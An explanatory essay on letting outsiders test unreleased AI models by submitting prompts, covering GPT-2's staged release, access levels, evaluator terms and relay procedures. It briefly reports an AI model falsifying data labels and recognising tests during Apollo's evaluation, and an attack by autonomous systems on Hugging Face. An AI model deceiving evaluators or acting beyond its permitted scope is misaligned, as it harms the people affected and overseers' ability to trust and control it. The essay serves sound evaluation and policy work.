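# Letting outsiders test an unreleased AI model by sending in prompts

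## What a prompt-submission scheme is and why a developer would run one

A prompt-submission scheme lets outsiders test an AI model without getting a copy of it or an account on it. They send in prompts, and someone with access to the model runs them and sends back the outputs. A developer might run such a scheme for a model it is unwilling to release. Outsiders might want one when everything they know about the model comes from its developer.

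Suppose a linguist doubts that a new model can keep track of who is holding what in a story. She writes a prompt, the text that the model receives: "Anna hands Ben a key. Ben drops it into the pocket of Carla's coat. Carla lends the coat to David. Who has the key?" She emails it to the developer and asks for ten runs at the ordinary settings. An employee runs it and sends back all ten outputs, right and wrong. In seven of them David has the key, so the linguist has learned something about the model that its developer did not choose to show her.

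She is the submitter and the employee is the operator. An arrangement like theirs, in which a person runs the prompts by hand, is a relay. The operator doesn't have to work for the developer, because a third party who already has access to the model can also run the prompts.

The ten outputs differ because software chooses each word partly at random. The model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next, the software uses those probabilities to draw one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each output drawn for the same prompt is a sample. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and which run to billions in a large model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission, alter it and pass it on, so arguments about releasing a model are mostly about releasing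 its weights. The linguist has what engineers call black-box access, which means she can see inputs and outputs but not the weights or anything else inside the model.

LMSYS, a group that runs a public site for comparing models, calls a model unreleased if its weights are not open and it is not available through any public interface or service (reposted in Willison (2024)).

### From published examples to downloadable weights

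Hunter sorts language models into three tiers: closed ones such as Gopher, which nobody outside the company could use; queryable ones such as ChatGPT; and open-source ones such as GPT-J, whose internals are public. Prompt submission falls between closed and queryable, a range wide enough to need finer divisions.

The least a developer can offer is published examples of the model's outputs. This takes almost no work and carries little risk, because the developer reads every output before publishing it. Readers learn that the model succeeded at a task at least once. They learn more if the developer publishes many outputs without selecting them, but they still can't choose the prompts.

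With a relay, the linguist gets an answer to her own question, though the outputs are few and arrive slowly. The developer has to use staff time on her request, and it may have to send her an output that it would never have put in an announcement. It also runs some risk of giving a stranger something harmful, which it can reduce by screening prompts before running them and outputs before returning them. One relay-like case involved the base model of GPT-3.5, the version before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The LessWrong notice *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access to the GPT-3.5 base model* says that safety researchers and creative writers could ask to reach it through an intermediary.

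A batch is many prompts run together, without anyone waiting to read each answer. The linguist could send five hundred versions of her story with different names, objects and numbers of handovers, and find out how many handovers it takes for the model to lose track of the key. But she can't follow an odd answer with a better question while the batch runs. The developer does less work per prompt, but a human screener can give each one less attention.

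On a public server, anybody can type a prompt into a web page and read the output in seconds. Adam King's site Talk to Transformer offered this from May 2019 for the versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published. Users try things that a research team would not think of, and they can respond to the output with new prompts. The developer can no longer read every prompt before the model runs it, so it has to rely on filters and usage limits.

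The next option is a programming interface, usually called an API, through which the outsider's own software sends prompts to the developer's machines. OpenAI announced one for GPT-3 in June 2020, and GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* reports that dozens of research papers used it, including studies of the model's bias and capabilities. An interface can also expose more than text. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* divides researchers' access into five categories. The first, sampling, can include automated prompting, choosing the method that selects the words, and seeing the words' probabilities. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, is a separate category. The drawback of an interface is that outsiders can use it to generate ten thousand fake reviews as easily as to send ten thousand test questions.

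The last option is to let outsiders download the model's weights. They can then inspect its inner workings, retrain it and run experiments that the developer never hears about, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

The order is rough, because a scheme's risk depends on who sends the prompts as well as on the channel. A batch from a laboratory the developer knows may well be less dangerous than a single prompt from an anonymous account.

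### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included several long passages written by the model. OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because it was concerned that people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called this decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

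OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it had chosen the displayed passages by hand, though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". It also said that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but that the model could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects. Anyone who draws a few samples on a common subject and keeps the best will therefore nearly always have a good one to show.

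A few journalists could use OpenAI's full model before the announcement, but researchers could not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" and complained that nobody outside the company could tell how advanced or frightening the model really was. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, raised the objection most relevant to prompt submission in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He examined one of the displayed passages, in which GPT-2 continues a news item about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. He wrote that OpenAI had chosen both the prompt and the best of several outputs. Errors are harder to notice in a story about talking unicorns, because a sentence that would look like nonsense elsewhere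 may seem to fit. He still found contradictions. The unicorns are named for a single horn but have four, and a discovery that the prompt presents as news turns out to be two centuries old. Zhang later corrected his article because he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the chosen stories. The correction considerably weakens his complaint about the outputs but not his complaint about the prompt, because outsiders can't learn from any number of unselected samples how the model would have answered their own questions.

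Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to him in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried less about long fake articles than about huge numbers of short comments. When somebody flooded the US telecoms regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the campaign, but a model like GPT-2 could write every comment differently. He expected somebody to copy the model within months whatever OpenAI did, but thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond. He also saw legitimate research uses, and suggested giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specific, well-defined projects.

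In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that eighty graphics processors could train a model like GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps double that with the inevitable mistakes. A government bent on disinformation could easily pay this, but a small organisation that wanted to defend itself could not. For people without such money, the technology would stay "abstract and mysterious". Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

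None of the four proposed that OpenAI simply run other people's prompts for them. It is unclear who first suggested that a developer take prompts by email, or put an unreleased model on a public server with voting. LMSYS was offering developers anonymous public previews of unreleased models by April 2024, but this doesn't show where the idea came from.

A relay would have suited this dispute rather well. Zhang could have tested the model on a subject other than unicorns, and people in the position Howard described could have seen what it did with their own material. Zelikman feared a large volume of output, which an employee mailing out ten samples at a time would not produce. The argument for a relay is much weaker when a single answer can do damage, such as a working attack on a widely used program. Limiting the number of samples gives no protection in that case, so safety depends entirely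 on the screening.

OpenAI instead released the model in stages, publishing a version with 345 million weights in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. In May it also released outputs from all four sizes of the model, about 250,000 samples for each combination of size and sampling setting, so that others could study bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. Releasing so many samples dealt with the problem of selected outputs, but it didn't change who chose the prompts.

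OpenAI picked partners to study GPT-2 more closely, and its August follow-up named four: Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. Their projects needed different kinds of access. The Cornell researchers showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% believed GPT-2's text, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate how a propagandist would work. A study like that needs only outputs, which an operator willing to run many prompts could have supplied. The Texas group wanted to know whether GPT-2's text was still detectable after further training on specialised material, which they could not have learned by submitting prompts.

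The full GPT-2 model came out in November 2019. OpenAI had by then seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to a report in The Verge excerpted by Slashdot. People quickly began trying prompts, such as a fake interview with an angry Moonman that Gizmodo shared. Five years later, Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI during the release, judged that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive, at what scale, and how bad they will be (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Outside prompts could have improved only part of that forecast, because they show what a model can write but not who will use it for harm.

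### Grover, and what happens when researchers are refused

Some of the researchers whom OpenAI kept out built their own models. The best account of this is Toby Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had applied for access to GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, the team's lead author, remembered OpenAI offering a demo of the second- or third-largest version, with no weights and no control over how the software chose each word. The lack of control mattered because OpenAI's method chose only from the most likely words, which makes text easy for a detector to recognise, and the team wanted to study fakes that would be harder to catch.

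Researchers trained Grover, a model similar in design to GPT-2 that writes fake news from a given headline and web address. They began the project in April 2019 and finished by late May. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The researchers also built detectors that could identify Grover's articles.

Like OpenAI, the Grover team kept its largest model off the internet at first, but it gave the model to researchers who asked. Zellers searched the web for the names of people who wrote to him, then emailed them the weights. He told Shevlane that a real-looking name helped, and perhaps a university address. Shevlane calls the process very insecure, which seems fair, because one bad guess would have put a complete copy of the model beyond recall. The same light check would have been far less alarming for a prompt relay, since an impostor would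 have received only a few pages of text and the operator could have stopped answering. A developer can therefore be less strict about whom it lets in if they can only send prompts. But prompt access doesn't suit every research question. OpenAI had offered the Grover team a demo, which is more than a relay, and it was no use for the question they had.

Other copyists had similar motives. Graduate students at Brown University who reproduced GPT-2 and published the result had also wanted to study the original and had not got access. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, spent about 200 hours on a copy and announced that he would publish it unless somebody talked him out of it. The LessWrong post *The hacker learns to trust* recounts how people did so, and his copy had turned out weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model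 from malicious users for about four to seven months. He thinks it would have worked better if OpenAI had been able to hand more of the research to outsiders, since many people copied the model because they lacked access. A developer therefore has a self-interested reason to run a prompt scheme, though only for outsiders whose questions can be answered by sending in prompts.

A doctoral student at Berkeley, interviewed by Shevlane, doubted other people's advances until he could probe them himself, and thought the field found out what a model could do through open release. But testers might then discover that the model was open to misuse, "and at that point, it's too late". A prompt-submission scheme lets outsiders do at least some of their probing while the developer can still decide against release.

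### Structured access

In 2022 Shevlane called the general idea "structured access". The developer keeps the model on machines it controls and lets other people use it without giving them a copy, under technical limits and agreed terms. The reasoning is that a model has many uses, some of them harmful, and publishing its weights permanently enables all of them. A developer that keeps the model can permit some uses, refuse others, and change its decisions as it learns more.

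He studied GPT-3's programming interface most closely, and prompt submission is a stricter version of it. With an interface, the developer mostly sets rules in advance and looks for abuse afterwards. In a relay, an operator can read each prompt before the model processes it. This gives the developer about as much control as it can have while still letting outsiders ask their own questions. But the outsiders get slower answers and less privacy, and they have to trust the operator to return what the model actually produced.

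In 2026 the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they release to the public, including some that only selected organisations can use. The essay *Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between the models available to a laboratory's employees and those available to outside researchers and auditors the "model access gap", and warns that it may grow. It asks for parity, largely so that people outside the laboratories can use the best models for safety work themselves. Prompt submission cannot provide that, because sustained research can't be done by emailing prompts to a developer. But it can let an auditor or a sceptical linguist check a particular claim about a model that they would otherwise know only from its developer's description.

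## Deciding who may submit and on what terms

A developer that agrees to run outsiders' prompts must decide whose prompts to run and what the submitters may do with the outputs. It can accept anyone, choose among applicants, work only with partners it has picked, or admit only people a government has approved.

### Open to anyone

Even when a scheme is open to everyone, some people can't use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish available models from accessible ones. People may lack the money or technical skill to use an available model, or it may work badly in their language. A web page with a text box removes most of the skill barrier, including for malicious users. People used the early interfaces of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code.

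Anonymity makes abuse easy. A blocked submitter can return under another name, and one person can fill the queue under twenty names. In an open relay, somebody also has to read all the junk. At three minutes each, a thousand emails take fifty hours, more than one employee's working week.

Letting anyone submit prompts would suit the linguist with her story about the key, since she has no ties to the developer and her question is harmless. It would be reckless if a single answer from the model could do damage.

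### By application

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* gave them a few weeks to apply, until 10 January 2025. The company wanted new tests for dangerous capabilities and controlled demonstrations of how its reasoning models could cause serious harm. It hoped outsiders would bring fresh perspectives, and stressed that the programme did not replace its formal safety testing.

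Requiring an application screens out some questions as well as some people. The linguist would probably have been rejected, because keeping track of a key is not obviously a safety problem. An application also gives people a reason to lie about their purpose. Someone who wants a harmful output can describe it as a demonstration of harm, and the reviewer has to know the field well enough to notice the lie.

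Reviewing applications properly takes skilled staff, and developers have not always provided them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and others (2024) collected complaints about researcher access programmes from their own work and from colleagues. Knowing somebody at the company seemed to help. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, perhaps because the company had assigned few people to a long backlog. The authors admit that their sample is skewed because it leaves out researchers who never tried, and the legal risk may have put some of them off.

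They propose letting universities and non-profit organisations do the vetting, as the University of Michigan has already done for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Each institution would admit its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. In a relay, the linguist's university could vouch for her, and the developer would only have to check that it had done so. They also acknowledge that a company could accept only a few institutions and leave out those critical of it.

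### Named partners

OpenAI listed its outside testers in a reply printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). They were the American and British government AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They tested early versions of the o3 model as well as the launch candidates.

This rule excludes almost everybody, including the linguist and most of the company's critics. Misuse is unlikely because the developer knows every tester and has a contract with each. The greater danger is leniency, because the developer chooses the testers, and those who hope to be invited back have a reason to be kind. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and partly addresses this danger by never making payment depend on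 the results.

The developer's best reason for working with known partners is that it can give them more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI let testers in cybersecurity and biosafety try versions with and without safety measures, and several groups read the model's written reasoning. But each partner takes a lot of work to manage. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest having a dedicated employee handle the contact. They also warn that testers who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

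In November 2026, OpenAI extended the partner model by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

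Many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

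OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily done this with credible partners, but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He was most doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and whose role looked to him like contract work. The critics seem right about the pledge, since Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. That doesn't settle whether the pilot will find anything useful, and Transluce's team was due to start only in early December.

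The pilot followed a dispute over contact with evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR. He considered that communication part of his job.

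### Partners approved by a government

In June 2026 OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration, which had asked for the restriction. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) counted about twenty partners. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had grown worried about cyberattacks after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws in software.

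OpenAI complied but objected, saying it did not want this process to "become the long-term default". It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. It also argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, though it conceded that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

The twenty were customers and not necessarily testers, but an approved list of people who may submit prompts would create the same difficulties. OpenAI had not published their names, so outsiders could not judge whether officials had chosen them well or favoured friendly companies. Foreigners may lose access altogether. Earlier in June Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of releasing them, to comply with an order that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a security expert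 at Stanford, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those that other public models also posed.

The best argument for letting government officials decide is that they may know about threats they can't discuss. But when a government limits access on security grounds, fewer people can check whether those grounds are sound. The review also costs public money, and the developer loses sales because of the delay.

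Even a government tester may have to wait for access. In September 2026, *Politico* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly's article appeared.

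If the report is right, the White House asked only for a delay. But the British institute usually tests models before their public release, and a delay past the launch date would prevent that. An acceptable compromise might have been for American officials to run the institute's prompts and send back the outputs, though the institute would have had to show them its tests.

A developer can set different rules for different kinds of prompts. It could accept prompts for short stories about keys from anybody, up to ten per person, and ask for a university's backing before running any prompt about viruses or software exploits. It would then spend most of its checking time on the few prompts that could do damage.

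### How much access a submitter gets

AI developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues published their taxonomy in January 2026 to fill this gap. It separates what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

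The lowest level of model access is none before release. The next is black-box access, which lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internals, such as word probabilities, or lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal calculations. Developers can also share information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, their own test results and their safety measures. A developer might reveal only which topics it excluded from the training data, or it might let evaluators search the data themselves.

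The paper combines these into three access levels and matches each to a phrase that the Code uses to explain "appropriate".

| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A large jump in capabilities |
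| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The researchers who equate AL1 with best practice are giving their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. A developer can't assume AL1 is legally safe on the basis of their paper.

Prompt submission belongs at AL1, which covers more than one might expect. Black-box access at this level includes using early versions of a model, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning, and runs with the safety filters switched off. An operator could provide any of these by email. A developer might be more willing to provide them through a relay, with its screening, than through an interface.

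The minimal information is easy to provide as well. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text) and a description of the tools the model can use. Without this information, the linguist can't tell whether the model lost track of the key or was following an instruction to keep its answers to one word. If she asks for different sampling settings, the taxonomy classes that as grey-box access, although an operator can fulfill the request in seconds. Some research needs more than the model's outputs, whatever the settings.

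The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scoring of AI developers, used a looser definition of black-box access. It counted access as black-box even if the developer handled the requests itself and limited their number, so a relay could have earned the point. The 2024 edition kept the same indicators, but the December 2025 edition revised them, so a relay may no longer count.

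### Publishing the results

Suppose the linguist had signed the kind of agreement that OpenAI used for its partners in 2025. According to the published excerpts, confidential information includes the outputs of models that the public can't yet use. Her ten answers about Carla's coat would be secret, and she would need written approval to publish anything about them. Under another excerpt, the secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and academic findings from a publicly released version of the model are exempt.

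OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. It cites reports it has approved, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. These show that OpenAI approves some publications, but they don't show whether it has blocked others. The excerpts set no limit on its reasons for refusing.

Later terms are more precise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 give a developer time to fix problems before publication and let it ask for redactions. Under Apollo's terms for the November pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees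 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. The right is valuable because if OpenAI silently removed the evidence for a claim, readers would not know to trust the claim less.

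Transluce has editorial control of its report and may disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report, including those results. A prompt scheme with this restriction would be nearly pointless for the public, which needs outside evidence most about models it can't try. Companies do have commercial reasons to keep quiet about unreleased models, and a board committee can at least act on what it reads.

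In a relay, the operator sees the outputs before the submitter does, so the developer has little need for a long review of the submitter's draft before publication. A week is enough to check it for errors about the settings. A finding that other people could exploit, such as a prompt that defeats the safety measures, calls for a longer wait. Security researchers usually keep such discoveries confidential for about 90 days so that the company can fix the flaw. A developer could adopt the same limit and let submitters publish when it expires, whether or not the developer has replied.

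### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Most developers' terms of service forbid people to coax harmful outputs from a model, which safety testers often have to do. The companies want these terms to deter malicious users, but Longpre and colleagues found that the terms also deter researchers. The group knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, lost money each time because the company gave no refunds.

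"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", published in March 2024, proposes a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, it would give up claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Under the technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if it suspends one by mistake.

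Attackers might pose as researchers to gain legal protection. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" answers that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who causes harm or ignores the reporting rules gets none. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious user long before any court looks at the case. The paper accepts that suspensions are the harder problem, and proposes having universities vet researchers in advance or giving suspended users an independent appeal.

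In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, which in some countries bans generating certain images even for a test.

Longpre and colleagues wrote about released models that people reach through their own accounts. With a relay, the linguist has no account to lose, and she can hardly be accused of breaking into a computer when an employee chose to run her prompt. But if the operator is a third party, as with the proxy access to code-davinci-002, the base model of GPT-3.5, other people's prompts put the operator's account at risk. The developer should therefore extend its promise to operators. It should also tell submitters that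 a refused prompt won't count against them, or they will send only cautious prompts.

### How long the access lasts and who can end it

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. In that time they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Developers have reason to hurry because a longer evaluation ties up staff and may delay the launch. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators test a version nobody will use.

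In 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. More time would have let Apollo try less recognisable tests, but might not have stopped Astra from identifying them as tests.

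Slow replies make a short deadline worse. If a relay takes two business days to answer, a submitter can get ten rounds of questions and answers in 20 business days, but only two in a week. The linguist would spend one finding out that her first prompt was ambiguous. A developer that can't extend the deadline can answer faster or let her prepare her prompts on an older model beforehand.

The developer can usually end access at any time, and a government may force it to, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Transluce negotiated some protection against arbitrary decisions by OpenAI. It can appeal disagreements about access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the board's safety committee. OpenAI still decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

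A developer won't set up a board committee for a volunteer who emails ten prompts, but she could reasonably ask for a reason if it stops answering, and for the outputs of any prompts it had already accepted. She should also ask how long the developer will keep the same version of the model running, because nobody can repeat her test once that version is gone.

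## Relaying prompts by email or message

Anyone with access to a model and an email account can run a relay. It is harder to make sure that the submitter, and later readers of her results, can tell exactly what the operator did. A sound procedure for the linguist with her story about the key would go as follows.

1. The linguist fills in a request form. She gives the exact text of each prompt, the model she wants to test, and the answer she would count as right. She also states whether the operator may reword a prompt that a filter blocks.
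2. She and the operator agree on the settings before the first run. The most important is usually the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable word.
3. They agree on the number of samples, say ten per prompt. The operator stops at ten, however tempting an eleventh may be.
4. The operator pastes in each prompt exactly as she wrote it, typing errors included. Every sample gets a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
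5. The operator keeps a log of the date, the model version, the settings, the system prompt and the text actually sent. Refusals, crashes and repeated runs go into the log too.
6. The operator sends back the log and every output, in the order in which the model produced them. If an output is too dangerous to send, the operator tells her that it exists and why it is missing.

Most documented relays lacked at least one of these steps, and it is usually easy to see what problems this caused.

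### GPT-3 in 2020

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, repeatedly asked OpenAI for research access to GPT-3. OpenAI put them off, although it was giving access to journalists. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who already had access, offered to run their tests. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) complained that OpenAI's decision had left them with few examples and little time, so they might have missed more serious problems.

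Most of their prompts were little stories for the model to continue. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests that Summers-Stay ran that August. He used two settings, temperature zero and one he preferred. His preferred setting had a temperature of 0.7, limited the software to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, and penalised words already used in the text. He ran nine tests only at temperature zero. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which they defined as nearly correct or barely possible.

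The result could depend on the settings. One story asks how to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow for it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 continued the story by having you cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top. At Summers-Stay's settings, it had you take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Their article printed only the table-saw answer. In another story, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the birth. GPT-3 gave the right birthplace at temperature zero and the wrong one at Summers-Stay's settings. To their credit, Marcus and Davis published the complete record, so readers can see these differences. But Summers-Stay drew only one sample at his preferred settings, so nobody can tell how often GPT-3 would have taken the table apart.

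The way Marcus and Davis chose the prompts weakened their results more. Before sending the prompts to Summers-Stay, they tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer and kept no record of the ones they dropped. They themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless".

A pseudonymous blogger agreed about the totals and argued that the individual results were misleading too. AI Dungeon might have produced a hundred unrecorded successes for every failure on the list. If the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, every test on the list would have been a failure, so the score depended heavily on some poorly understood difference between them. The blogger also objected to the grading. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask his neighbour to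 share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis failed it because nobody does that in a restaurant. The blogger replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either. That objection is surely right, and a scoring rule written beforehand would have avoided the dispute, though the sawn door would fail under any reasonable rule.

Marcus and Davis seem never to have answered the blogger directly. They had already admitted the problem with selection. In 2022, when GPT-3 was open to the public, they ran 80 of the examples themselves on a newer version, with a stricter written standard for what counted as a failure. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, though they found the newer answers much less bizarre.

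Davis and Marcus were partly responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rerun six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed and got four correct answers. They objected that retesting only the failures can show improvement but never deterioration, and gave the example of a sum about frogs on a log that GPT-3 got right in 2020 and wrong in 2022. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to their own work, because their use of AI Dungeon had removed successes before they began to count.

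Testers who have their own accounts may still report results selectively. At about the same time, Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, posted further results that he called "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten correct answers to variations on one story. He disclosed this, but readers still can't work out a success rate. In a relay, if the operator sends back only the interesting outputs, the submitter can't work out a success rate either, and she may never learn that outputs were left out.

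These results come from models that are now very old. Today's public models answer the grape juice and dining table prompts correctly, and anyone can check this in a minute without a relay.

### DALL-E 2 in 2022

In spring 2022, OpenAI had given only a limited number of people access to DALL-E 2, its model for making pictures from captions. One of them tested it with two colleagues. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) describes their test of fourteen deliberately difficult captions, with ten images for each at the default settings. Five of the captions produced at least one image that fully satisfied the request, but none produced ten.

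Someone could honestly report this as five successes out of fourteen or as none. The three authors suggest that the right measure depends on the use. An illustrator who will pick the best picture needs only one good image in ten, and generating more images makes her more likely to get one. A system that people have to trust in dangerous situations must meet a much higher standard. The linguist should therefore state on her request form what a right answer is and how many right answers out of ten would count as a pass.

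One caption described a donkey playing tug-of-war against an octopus while a cat jumped over the rope. The software rejected it with a policy warning, probably because of the letters "war". The authors rewrote it so that the two animals were "playing a game", each holding one end of a rope. None of the ten pictures got more than one of the relations between the animals and the rope right. But the new caption had more clauses and no longer named a familiar game, so the pictures don't show how DALL-E 2 would have handled the original. The paper prints both versions, so readers can judge the substitution, which they couldn't have done if the person entering the prompts had changed the caption without telling anyone.

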